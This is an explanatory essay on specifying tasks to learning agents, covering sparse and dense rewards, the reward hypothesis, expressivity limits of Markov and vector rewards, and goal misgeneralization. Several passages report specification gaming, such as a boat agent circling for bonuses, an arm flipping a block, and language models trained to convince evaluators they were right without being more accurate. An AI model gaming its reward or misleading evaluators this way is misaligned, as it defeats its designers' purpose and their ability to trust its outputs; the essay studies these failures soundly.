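# Specifying tasks for learning agents: whether sparse rewards are too coarse and richer specifications help

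## What it means to specify a task to a learning agent

Specifying a task to a learning agent means conveying what the agent should achieve. The designer may supply a numerical reward, recordings of the task done well, a list of criteria, an instruction in words, or a mix of these. Training then shapes the agent's behaviour to fit this specification, which may differ from what the designer intended.

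*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes that difference with three terms. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, for instance that a robot carry a mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that subtracts points for slowness and a misplaced mug. The revealed specification is what the robot does. Much of the dispute about task specification concerns one kind of design specification, the reward, and whether a single number that arrives rarely is too coarse to express what a person wants.

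### The agent and its reward

An agent, in this sense, is a program that acts in a series of steps. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does, usually by giving each available action a probability. A reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust the policy by trial and error so that the rewards add up to as much as possible over time. That total is the return. Designers commonly weight later rewards less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

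return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a coin is worth 10. A coin that the agent picks up on its tenth step adds 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9, to the return. The same coin on the twentieth step adds about 1.4. Discounting therefore makes a quicker route worth more, even though the reward function has no term for time.

A requester, usually the designer, specifies a task by expressing what they have in mind in some form that the agent must then act on. The requester seldom knows the right sequence of actions. If they did, they could write an ordinary program. Instead, they have an intended goal, which is what they want the agent to pursue, including in situations that never came up in training. Specifying this goal is hard mostly because nobody can list those situations in advance.

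### One task in five forms

Take the task of fetching a coin from a maze. A designer could express it in any of these ways.

| Form | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 10 when the agent reaches the coin, 0 at every other step |
| Dense reward | The same 10, plus a small penalty at every step that grows with the distance to the coin |
| Multi-objective reward | Separate scores for collecting the coin, avoiding collisions and saving time |
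| Demonstration | Recordings of a person steering through mazes to the coin |
| Instruction | The words "fetch the coin", which the agent receives along with its view of the maze |

A sparse reward arrives rarely, typically once, when the task is completed. A dense reward arrives at many steps along the way. Designers often create one through reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to a task's reward to speed up learning. A multi-objective reward is a list of scores instead of a single number, though someone must still decide how to weigh, for example, speed against avoiding collisions. For systems that write text, the nearest equivalent is a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria used to score each answer. A verifier is the program or model that checks during training whether an answer meets a criterion or passes a test.

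Demonstrations save the designer from writing a formula, but as Rudner and Toner point out, they only work for tasks that people can demonstrate. An instruction is the easiest of the five to write, but the agent must be able to connect the word "coin" with the object in the maze. Training also still needs some signal of whether the agent complied, so in practice designers usually combine an instruction with a reward or demonstrations.

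*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses "task specification" more broadly, to include the choice of training environment. There is a good case for that usage, but it makes it hard to ask whether a designer does better to improve the reward or to change the mazes, which the narrower sense keeps separate.

### Rare signals and ambiguous ones

People who call a reward too coarse may mean that the agent receives it too rarely to learn from, or that it is consistent with several different goals. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

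Rare rewards are a problem because reinforcement learning compares attempts, making the actions in better-scoring ones more likely and those in worse-scoring ones less likely. When every attempt scores zero, there is no difference to learn from. Language models regularly run into this problem when developers train them on mathematics. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual reward as 1 if the final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A model that almost never finds the correct answer by chance may never receive any signal.

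Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, isolated the difficulty with a puzzle. A small language model read a description of a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes extending from a centre, and had to write out the path to a named endpoint. The model never succeeded before training, and plain reinforcement learning did not change that. Two methods that give credit for intermediate steps also failed. Both grade a step by whether it raises the success rate of attempts continued from that point, so if no continuation succeeds, every step gets a grade of zero and the dense reward adds no information. When a more capable model wrote the continuations, at least half the steps received non-zero grades, but the small model still did not learn.

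Mixing in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, worked without any change to the reward. Graphs with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer. This is one model on one puzzle, but it shows that a designer can sometimes make rewards less rare without changing the specification.

The frequency of reward also doesn't measure how hard a task is. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define reward density as the share of possible moves that give more than the base reward, and call rewards sparse when that share is above zero but far below one. They removed up to four unrewarded moves from a small maze where 3 of 101 moves were rewarded. This raised the density, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often. In another environment, agents had to cross laser beams on the way to the exit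 and were rewarded for each crossing either immediately or up to four steps later. The density was the same in every version, but agents learned better policies the sooner the reward came.

How often a reward arrives is also a different matter from whether it is right. The sparse coin reward is exact, since the only way to earn it is to reach the coin. Now suppose a designer tries to help by paying 1 for every step that brings the agent closer and charging nothing for steps away. Leaving the discount aside, an agent that starts twelve steps from the coin and walks straight to it earns 12 + 10 = 22, and the level ends. An agent that shuttles between two squares earns 1 every second step, which comes to 50 over a level of 100 steps. The reward arrives constantly and ranks dithering above fetching. Krakovna and colleagues report a boat-racing agent that went wrong in much this way, circling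 for bonus targets when it should have finished the course. (A restricted kind of shaping, called potential-based, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.)

Dense rewards can also distort the result without so plain a loophole. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target under three reward functions:

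- a guiding reward, which penalised distance from the target and paid 1 inside it;
- a contact reward, which paid 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere;
- a minimum-time reward, which charged 1 for every step until the fingertip came to rest on the target.

They class the minimum-time version as an extreme form of sparse reward because it gives the same number at every step. Over 30 runs of each, the arms learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward. Once trained, though, the minimum-time arms reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version of the task and twice as fast in the hard one. The versions differed in more than reward density, since only the minimum-time version ended the episode at the target and required the arm to stop there.

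Sparse rewards can also be inexact, because the designer must describe the outcome correctly. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* includes a task that rewards the model whenever a target sequence appears anywhere in its output. The experimenters had to add a length penalty to stop the model from getting the reward by rambling.

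A reward can leave the task ambiguous even when it is exact and the agent earns it easily. In the video game CoinRun, introduced by *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left of each level, and a coin at the far right is the only source of reward. Suppose one reward function gives 10 for touching the coin and another gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end. On these levels, both give the same reward at the same moment. Every policy therefore earns the same return under either function, so no amount of training on these levels can favour "get the coin" over "go right". *CoinRun* (2023) states that the two functions are equal on the training levels.

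"Go right" is then a proxy goal: a different goal that earns about the same reward in training. Which of the two the agent learns depends on something other than the reward, such as which is easier to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin, and their agents generally ran past it. A denser reward, such as one for nearness to the coin, would not have separated the two goals, because on the training levels it would also have rewarded nearness to the right-hand end. Scattering the coins in training does separate them, while leaving the reward as sparse as before.

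*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) makes the idea precise with the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal ("go to the corner") is also best for the intended goal ("go to the cheese"). It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. The definition of non-distinguishing deliberately doesn't require every policy that is best for the intended goal to be best for the proxy goal too. If the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner collects it without delay, so training on that level gives no signal against the proxy goal, even though a mouse trained only to reach the cheese could stop before the corner.

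### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is that the agent never learns the task, as with the ten-branch graph. Its training reward stays low, so the designer notices at once.

A reward function is misspecified when it gives some unwanted behaviour more reward than the wanted behaviour. Gaining reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose is called reward hacking, or what Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from language models, in which feedback on answers made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

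Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. During training, following an expert bot that knew the order worked well. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It steered skilfully around obstacles while its reward fell below zero, although it could observe the penalties as it received them.

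Shah and colleagues contrast this with a case where they flipped the agent's view upside down and the agent got stuck. That was a failure of capability, which is usually less harmful, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random would typically have scored 0 or 1.

Scoring an agent's bad behaviour with the original reward function helps to tell misspecification from misgeneralization. If the score is high, the function is at fault. If the score is low and the agent is plainly competent, the agent has learned a different goal. The literature draws the distinction less clearly. Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the specification is correct, whereas Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes it to an underspecified specification, meaning that several goals agree with it on the training data but differ on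 new data. The two descriptions fit the same events but differ on whether "the specification" means the reward function itself or only the rewards the agent received from it during training. The essay *Reward Function Design* notes that several of the field's terms have conflicting definitions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both faults can occur together, when a designer states the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalizes badly from that statement.

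### Four views and four questions

One view holds that a single reward for the outcome is the best specification, because it defines the goal and leaves the method open. Another holds that rewards are too coarse, because different tasks can end up with the same numbers, and that a richer medium such as words would lose less information. A third holds that any specification is only evidence of what the designer meant, so the agent must interpret it and may reasonably doubt it. A fourth holds that the goal an agent acquires depends more on its training situations and its own biases than on the form of the specification.

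These views differ on four questions, and experiments provide evidence on each. Do denser rewards bring an agent closer to the intended goal, or mainly speed up learning? Does scoring several criteria instead of one outcome reduce reward hacking? Do descriptions and feedback in words change which goal an agent learns? Does an agent still follow an explicit instruction when the reward favors different behavior?

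## The case for a single scalar reward, and the tasks it cannot express

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of the scalar rewards (single numbers, not lists) that an agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from this claim, now known as the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis covers dense rewards as well as sparse ones.

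The preference for rewarding outcomes comes more from the textbook that Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*. They advise designers to use the reward to convey what they want achieved, not how. In chess, for example, a program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, because a program rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them and still lose the game. This also makes the designer's job easier, since the designer must be able to recognise checkmate but need not know how to bring it about.

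*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, goes further and proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people study in natural and artificial intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. The paper argues that in a rich world, maximising even a simple reward is demanding. An agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects may have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps run a company. The designer doesn't need to specify a separate goal for each ability. Silver and colleagues also hold that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities", and they regard methods built for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

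In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton apply this view to agents that act in the world over long periods. They want these agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions and less from people's advance judgements, because people will not reward a good idea that they fail to appreciate. They argue that the reward should come from measurements. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked.

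### Which preferences a reward can express

Whether a single scalar reward can express every goal depends on what counts as a goal. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions. Since actions can have uncertain results, the preference must also rank gambles, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. They ask which of these preferences a scalar reward can reproduce exactly.

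The reward here is a Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depends only on the agent's latest step. Four of the five conditions, or axioms, come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose the designer of a mug-carrying robot prefers a delivery to the robot staying put, and staying put to a broken mug.

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them. They never find the two impossible to compare.
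- **Transitivity.** Preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third outcome into both options leaves the preference as it was. If a delivery beats staying put, then an even chance of delivery or breakage beats an even chance of staying put or breakage.
- **Continuity.** Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. There must be some chance of breakage at which the designer doesn't mind whether the robot sets off or stays put.

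A preference that meets these four conditions is equivalent to giving every history a number, its utility, and ranking gambles by their average utility. These utilities can be turned into rewards by giving the agent, after each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a step depends on everything that came before it, so it is not Markov.

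The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, closes this gap. If the designer prefers future A to future B, the preference for "t, then A" over "t, then B" must be γ(t) times as strong, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step t. Adding the same step before both futures can therefore weaken the preference but never reverse it. Strength of preference can be defined through choices between gambles, without assuming numbers in advance. When γ(t) is 1, for example, the designer must be indifferent between a coin toss that gives "t, then A" or B and one that gives "t, then B" or A.

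Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that, for every step t and every history h that follows it,

utility(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × utility(h)

Applying the formula to each later step gives the familiar discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount may vary between steps. They also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

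They say this neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis, because whether it holds depends on whether goals have to satisfy the axioms. One of them, David Abel, has since become more critical. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as one of the dogmas.

Psychologists have shown many times that people's choices violate the four classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer by distinguishing how people behave from how they would state their goals. Completeness is probably the hardest axiom to accept as a claim about human values, and they acknowledge that some philosophers consider justice and mercy incomparable. The axiom is easier to defend for an agent's specification, because the agent has to act even when its designer can't decide.

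### "Always go in the same direction"

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier approached the question from the designer's side. Alice has a task in mind, Bob is a learning agent, and Alice must find a reward that gets Bob to do the task. They allow her to think of the task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, each of which should earn more than any policy outside the set;
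- as an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- as an ordering of trajectories, the particular courses that events may take. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

For each of the three, they prove that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward can express. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid may go left, right, up or down, as long as it always goes in the same direction.

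The difficulty appears even with two rooms and two directions. The agent always passes through room 1 and then room 2, and in each room it steps left or right. The rewards for stepping left and right are a_L and a_R in room 1, and b_L and b_R in room 2.

| Policy | Acceptable | Return, without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | Yes | a_L + b_L |
| Right, then right | Yes | a_R + b_R |
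| Left, then right | No | a_L + b_R |
| Right, then left | No | a_R + b_L |

The two acceptable returns add up to a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher, so no choice of the four rewards can work. For example, a reward of 1 for every step left and 0 for every step right gives the acceptable policies returns of 2 and 0, and each unacceptable policy a return of 1. Discounting doesn't help, since it multiplies both room 2 rewards by the same factor.

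Suppose an agent can start in any cell of a full grid, and some reward makes "always left" and "always up" both optimal from every cell. Then left and up are both optimal moves in each cell, so an agent that goes left in some cells and up in others earns as much as one that always goes left or always goes up.

Skalse and Abate (2024) give the general condition in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A set of policies is exactly the set of best policies under some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all policies that keep to a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. A reward that pays 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other makes exactly those policies best. "Always go in the same direction" fails the condition because whether left is permitted in one cell depends on what the agent does in the others. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" also fails,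 because any reward that makes the random mixture a best policy makes "always rock" a best policy as well.

A single policy that specifies one action for each state always meets the condition, so if a task is one fixed way of behaving, some reward expresses it. But to write that reward in the obvious way, the designer would have to know the right action in every state, and rewarding outcomes was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

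Defenders of the scalar view can answer the two-room example well by adding memory to the state. If the state includes the direction of the first step, room 2 splits into "room 2 after left" and "room 2 after right". A reward of 1 for repeating the direction then gives the acceptable policies 1 and the others 0. Bowling and colleagues mention later work by Abel and others that resolves this kind of counterexample by constructing new states. Bowling and colleagues also explain what goes wrong without the added memory. The designer prefers left after a step left and right after a step right, so the earlier step reverses the preference and the fifth axiom fails.

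When the state includes what the agent has to remember, the number of states grows with the amount remembered. On the grid, remembering one direction multiplies the number of states by about four. A task that depends on the exact sequence of ten moves would have to distinguish 4¹⁰ sequences, more than a million. Abel and colleagues left rewards based on history out of their study partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly, and Bowling and colleagues accept that an agent with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward. The problem is smaller for language models. A model's state while writing an answer is normally all the text so far, so a reward for the complete answer can already depend on every word of it.

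Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. No reward can express this preference, because two policies that differ only in that state produce identical events. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption. That assumption is reasonable if the environment never changes. But a designer who trains a robot in a building that never catches fire may care what it would do in a fire, and no reward it receives in that building will convey that preference.

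To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Because random sets are a poor guide to the tasks people want done, the experiment mainly shows that the counterexamples are not isolated oddities.

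They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know where Bob will be before she can write his reward. For a designer whose agent will meet unfamiliar surroundings, this is a more serious limitation than the one shown by the zigzagging agent.

### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

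Skalse and Abate mostly use a stricter test, in which a reward has to put all policies in the right order and not only pick out the best. They do so because training rarely finds the best policy, and the order of the imperfect ones therefore matters too.

They begin with tasks that have several objectives, each with its own reward, and prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ordering only if it is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This excludes many natural rules, apart from degenerate cases:

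- put safety first and use speed only to break ties;
- judge a policy by its worst score;
- count how many scores reach a target;
- maximise one score once another has reached a minimum.

The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

A weighted sum of objectives cannot express some preferences. Suppose a driverless taxi can take a direct route that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a cautious route that scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or a balanced route that scores 4 for each. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the balanced route always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5. No weights will select the balanced route, although a designer who judges each trip by its lower score would choose it.

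Memory lets a single reward express this task too. If the taxi keeps running totals of speed and safety, the reward at the end of the trip can be the lower of the two. This works only when the rule applies to each trip. Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns rules that apply to averages over many trips, where the designer's rule favors a different choice. A taxi that tosses a coin between the direct and cautious routes averages 5 on both scores and beats the balanced route, even though half its passengers get a ride that scores 0 for safety. No amount of memory can turn a rule of this kind into a reward, because the rule breaks the independence axiom.

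An absolute "safety first" rule violates the continuity axiom, because no gain in speed could make up for even the slightest loss of safety. Violating the axiom is probably unreasonable in this case, since a taxi that followed the rule strictly might never leave the depot. Most designers who say "safety first" mean that safety should have a very large weight, which a scalar reward can express.

Limits on an average are harder to dismiss. Bowling and colleagues show that they break independence. In a simplified version of their example, a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping average energy use within a limit. Plan A earns 1 and exactly meets the limit. Plan B earns 3 but exceeds the limit by 1 unit, so the company prefers A. Now suppose half of all trips follow plan C, which earns nothing and uses 1 unit less than the limit. If the other half follow A, average earnings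 are 0.5. If they follow B, average earnings are 1.5 and average energy use exactly meets the limit, so the company now prefers B.

That switch violates the independence axiom, yet most managers would make it without hesitation. A defender of scalar reward can reply that the limit stands in for a cost, and that a company that put a price on energy would again be maximizing a weighted sum. This may be true when the limit reflects an electricity bill, but a legal limit does not put a price on energy.

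Risk aversion is similarly difficult to express. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble averages 5.5, but a cautious designer may still prefer the certain 5. Economists usually model such caution with a function like the square root, which makes each extra unit count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can apply such a function to the return. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

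Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on what the agent already has. With nothing collected so far, the certain 5 is worth √5, about 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of √11, about 1.66. With 100 already collected, the certain option is worth √105, about 10.25, and the gamble is better at about 10.27. A Markov reward gives the same amounts in both cases. Bowling and colleagues class this as another breach of the fifth axiom and another case for adding memory. If the state includes the running total, the reward at each step can be the increase in the total's square root. Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar can represent attitudes to risk is therefore correct only for rewards that have access to the running total, which ordinary Markov rewards do not.

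The last class of tasks Skalse and Abate consider, modal tasks, is new to the field. A task is modal if it concerns what the agent could do and not only what it does, as in the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start". An agent can follow this instruction without ever going back. In any one environment, an ordinary reward is enough. In a maze, for instance, it could penalise every square from which the agent can't return to the start. But the designer has to work out which squares those are, and the list will be wrong for the next maze. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward captures a modal task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what the agent could do.

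Memory of the past doesn't help here, because two agents can have identical experiences even if a door has locked behind only one of them. The reward needs information about the environment itself. Skalse and Abate outline, but had not built, a method in which the agent learns its main task and also learns to estimate how well it could return to the start from each state. The reward then includes this estimate. The method could be of considerable benefit, because an agent that avoids irreversible steps is likely to do less damage if its designer gets another part of the reward wrong.

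### The argument for several numbers

Since so many tasks involve conflicting objectives, a designer might keep the objectives separate. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue for this in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct reply to Silver and colleagues. They propose a vector reward, also called a multi-objective reward. They answer the argument that scalar reward is the general case by saying that a single number is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors also cover single numbers, but not the reverse.

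Vamplew and colleagues draw part of their case from biology. Evolution may select for one thing, reproductive success, but the animals it produces respond to hunger, thirst, pain and company, and the value the brain places on food rises and falls with hunger. They think no single signal in the brain combines all this. This is not a very strong argument against scalar reward, because a reward that depends on the animal's state can also make food worth more to a hungry animal. They also agree that scalar reward could produce some of the abilities in question, such as knowledge and imitation.

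Their practical argument is better. An agent that learns from separate scores can learn good policies for many trade-offs. People can then inspect these policies, choose one, watch how it performs and switch to another without retraining the agent. An agent that received only the total has no information it can use to adapt when its designer's priorities change. Separate scores also make a bad decision easier to explain, because people can see what the agent gave up and what it gained in return. Somebody still has to choose the trade-off, but they can first see the results of each choice. Vamplew and colleagues don't claim that this would keep a superhumanly capable system under control.

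Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that vector rewards can express strictly more tasks than scalar ones. As Skalse and Abate describe the result, the designer specifies a task by dividing policies into good and bad. A vector reward expresses the task if every good policy reaches a set minimum on each component of the reward and every bad policy falls short on at least one.

Two scores without any memory can express the two-room task, which no single Markov reward can. One score gives +1 for stepping left in room 1 and −1 for stepping left in room 2, the other does the opposite, and the agent must get at least 0 on both. Going the same way twice gives 0 on both scores and passes, while changing direction gives +1 on one and −1 on the other and fails. However, an agent that tosses a coin in each room also averages 0 on both scores, so it passes despite changing direction half the time. Bowling and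 colleagues add that any advantage of vector rewards over scalar ones requires breaking at least one of the axioms.

Vector rewards are only one alternative. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective and determined, for every pair, whether one can express every ordering of policies that the other can. In many pairs, each can express orderings that the other can't. Linear temporal logic, for example, states a task as a formula that is true or false of a whole trajectory, such as "eventually reach the coin and never touch a wall". It can express some orderings that Markov rewards can't. But in a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy either satisfies the formula or fails it, so the logic can't rank three such policies as good, better and best, which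 a Markov reward can. A reward machine, which switches between reward functions as events occur and so has a small memory, can express everything that a Markov reward can and more, but it still can't express some orderings that the logic can.

The most expressive options seem impractical. Subramani and colleagues suspect that current techniques cannot optimise them in general. Multi-objective rewards come near the top of their ranking only if the designer may use as many separate rewards as there are possible transitions between states. With 100 states and 4 actions, that could mean 40,000 rewards.

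One of the 17 options scores each whole trajectory and ranks policies by their average score. When only finitely many trajectories are possible, and the designer judges policies by the trajectories they produce, any ordering that this option can't express must violate continuity or independence. Subramani and colleagues wonder whether a more expressive option would add much. A score for a whole trajectory is still a single number, so on this analysis the theorems count more against the Markov assumption than against scalar reward. The exceptions, which do count against scalar reward, are limits on averages, for those who find them reasonable, and tasks about what the agent could have done, which are not about trajectories.

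### A suitable reward may exist and still be hard to find

All these results concern whether a suitable reward exists. Vamplew and colleagues point out that knowing that one exists does little to show whether anyone can write it. One may describe a squirrel as maximising a single reward called survival, but that description doesn't help an engineer write a reward that makes a machine behave like a squirrel.

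Some of the proofs include a procedure for constructing a reward, but a designer who could supply the required inputs would already have done most of the work. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a reward for a given task or reports that none exists. It requires a complete model of the environment, together with the acceptable policies or an ordering. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that turns a preference into a reward and a discount, but the preference must already satisfy all five axioms.

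Abel and colleagues compared the algorithm's reward with the usual one on a well-known textbook grid of twelve squares, with a goal in one square and a fire in another. The agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves, and the only acceptable policies were two very cautious ones that never step towards the fire from a neighbouring square. With the algorithm's reward, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned policies that were close but did not quite match. In larger tasks, where no algorithm can supply the reward, even experts make mistakes when they write rewards by hand.

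Silver and Sutton's essay contains a partial answer, which is to let the reward adapt. A neural network would combine the measurements into one number, and the user's feedback would correct the combination over time, so the designer wouldn't have to find the right formula at the start. But Skalse and Abate note that most methods for learning a reward from people also assume a scalar Markov reward. If what the user wants doesn't fit that form, more feedback can improve the approximation but cannot make it exact.

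## The argument that rewards compress what the designer means

A reward that expresses the intended task exactly may also express several other tasks. Giulio Starace built a theory around this problem in a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*. The theory treats specifying a task as communication, in which the designer puts an idea into some language and the agent has to recover the idea from what it receives. Rewards and English are both such languages, and Starace expects rewards to lose more of the idea than English does.

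### From notion to expression

Starace calls the designer's idea a notion. The agent only has access to an expression of this notion, such as a reward, a recording or a sentence. Expressions usually leave things out, which Starace calls compression.

Intrinsic compression comes from the limits of a language. Nobody could ask for a room without chairs in a language that had no way of saying "not". Extrinsic compression comes from the speaker, who chooses a coarser expression than the language allows. People say "go to the block", although English would let them describe every breath and movement of the thigh.

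Once an expression has lost enough detail, it may fit several notions, as the coin reward fits both "get the coin" and "go right".

To compare languages, Starace uses entropy, which measures the average uncertainty about which of several possibilities holds:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of possibility x. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the field, are enough to find the right one. Starace conjectures that, for the same amount of engineering effort,

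H(reward) < H(words) ≤ H(notion)

There are two reasons to expect this. A reward is a single number, whereas words combine, so "red key" and "red ball" share the word "red", which an agent could reuse. People are also used to saying what they want in words, and they find both sparse and shaped rewards awkward to write.

Starace considers two other remedies. One is to run experiments that reveal what causes the reward, but this gets harder as more agents learn from fixed recordings. The other is to vary the training data, but variety may not break a correlation that nobody has noticed. This second objection is a good one, because a designer who scatters the coins must first suspect that the agent might be heading for the right-hand wall. The words "fetch the coin" exclude the wall even if the designer never thought of it, as long as the agent understands them.

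### Mistaking a correlate for the cause

Starace connects compression to goal misgeneralization through causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies a cause for the cause. The term comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), which concerns agents that learn by copying an expert.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the classic example of a self-driving car that learns from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard indicator lights up when the driver brakes. Since braking lasts more than a moment, a lit indicator is a good sign that the driver will still be braking in the next image, so the car learns to brake when the light is already on. This rule predicts the recorded driver's braking well, but it can't make the car start braking.

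De Haan and colleagues point out that such confusions are common when an agent acts in sequence, because its earlier actions change what it sees later. One symptom they describe is that an imitator with more information performs worse in new conditions. For example, an imitator learning to drive may do better if it can't see the dashboard, because it then has to watch the road.

The extra information here is in the agent's view, not in the specification, so this is consistent with the idea that richer specifications help. Each additional object in view is another possible explanation of what the expert did, whereas a better specification should rule explanations out. Demonstrations don't always rule them out. Hours of recorded driving contain far more detail than a single reward for arriving safely, but they can still leave it unclear whether the expert was responding to the indicator or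 the obstacle.

*CIVIL* (2025) gives a similar example, with a robot that learns from a person's demonstrations. Only a cup matters to the task, but a bowl is also in view. If their positions are correlated in training, the robot may learn to infer the cup's position from the bowl's. The paper proves for linear regression that the wrong weights can produce exactly the right actions while the correlation lasts, and wrong ones when it changes.

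Starace regards goal misgeneralization as a direct consequence of causal confusion, but that claim is probably too strong. The copying car has, in effect, a mistaken model of why the driver brakes, whereas an agent trained by reward needn't have any model of what causes the reward, because training only makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. It could learn to go right without representing the reward. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require a causal mistake either.

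The compression argument needs only the weaker premise that if two things always occur together in the data, the data cannot show which of them matters. *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language* makes the same point about a classifier that identifies birds by a picture's background. Preventing this "necessarily requires additional information beyond labeled data". That information need not be in words, though, since existing methods use labels for the misleading features or additional, better balanced pictures. The objection to these methods is their cost.

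### Does entropy measure ambiguity?

Starace assumes the ordering of the three entropies without proving it. Calculating the entropies would require a probability for everything a designer might want and for every way of expressing it, and nobody has those probabilities.

Even the claim that an expression has no more entropy than its notion is true only if each notion has one fixed expression, and Starace allows a notion to have several. Suppose there are eight equally likely tasks and the designer has two equally likely phrasings for each. The notion then has 3 bits of entropy and the expression has 4, but nothing is ambiguous, because every phrasing identifies one task. Suppose instead that the designer picks one of sixteen phrases at random, whatever the task. The expression again has 4 bits of entropy but gives no information about the task.

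What matters is the uncertainty about the notion N that remains once the agent has the expression E, written H(N | E). The information that the expression conveys is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(N; E) = H(N) − H(N | E)

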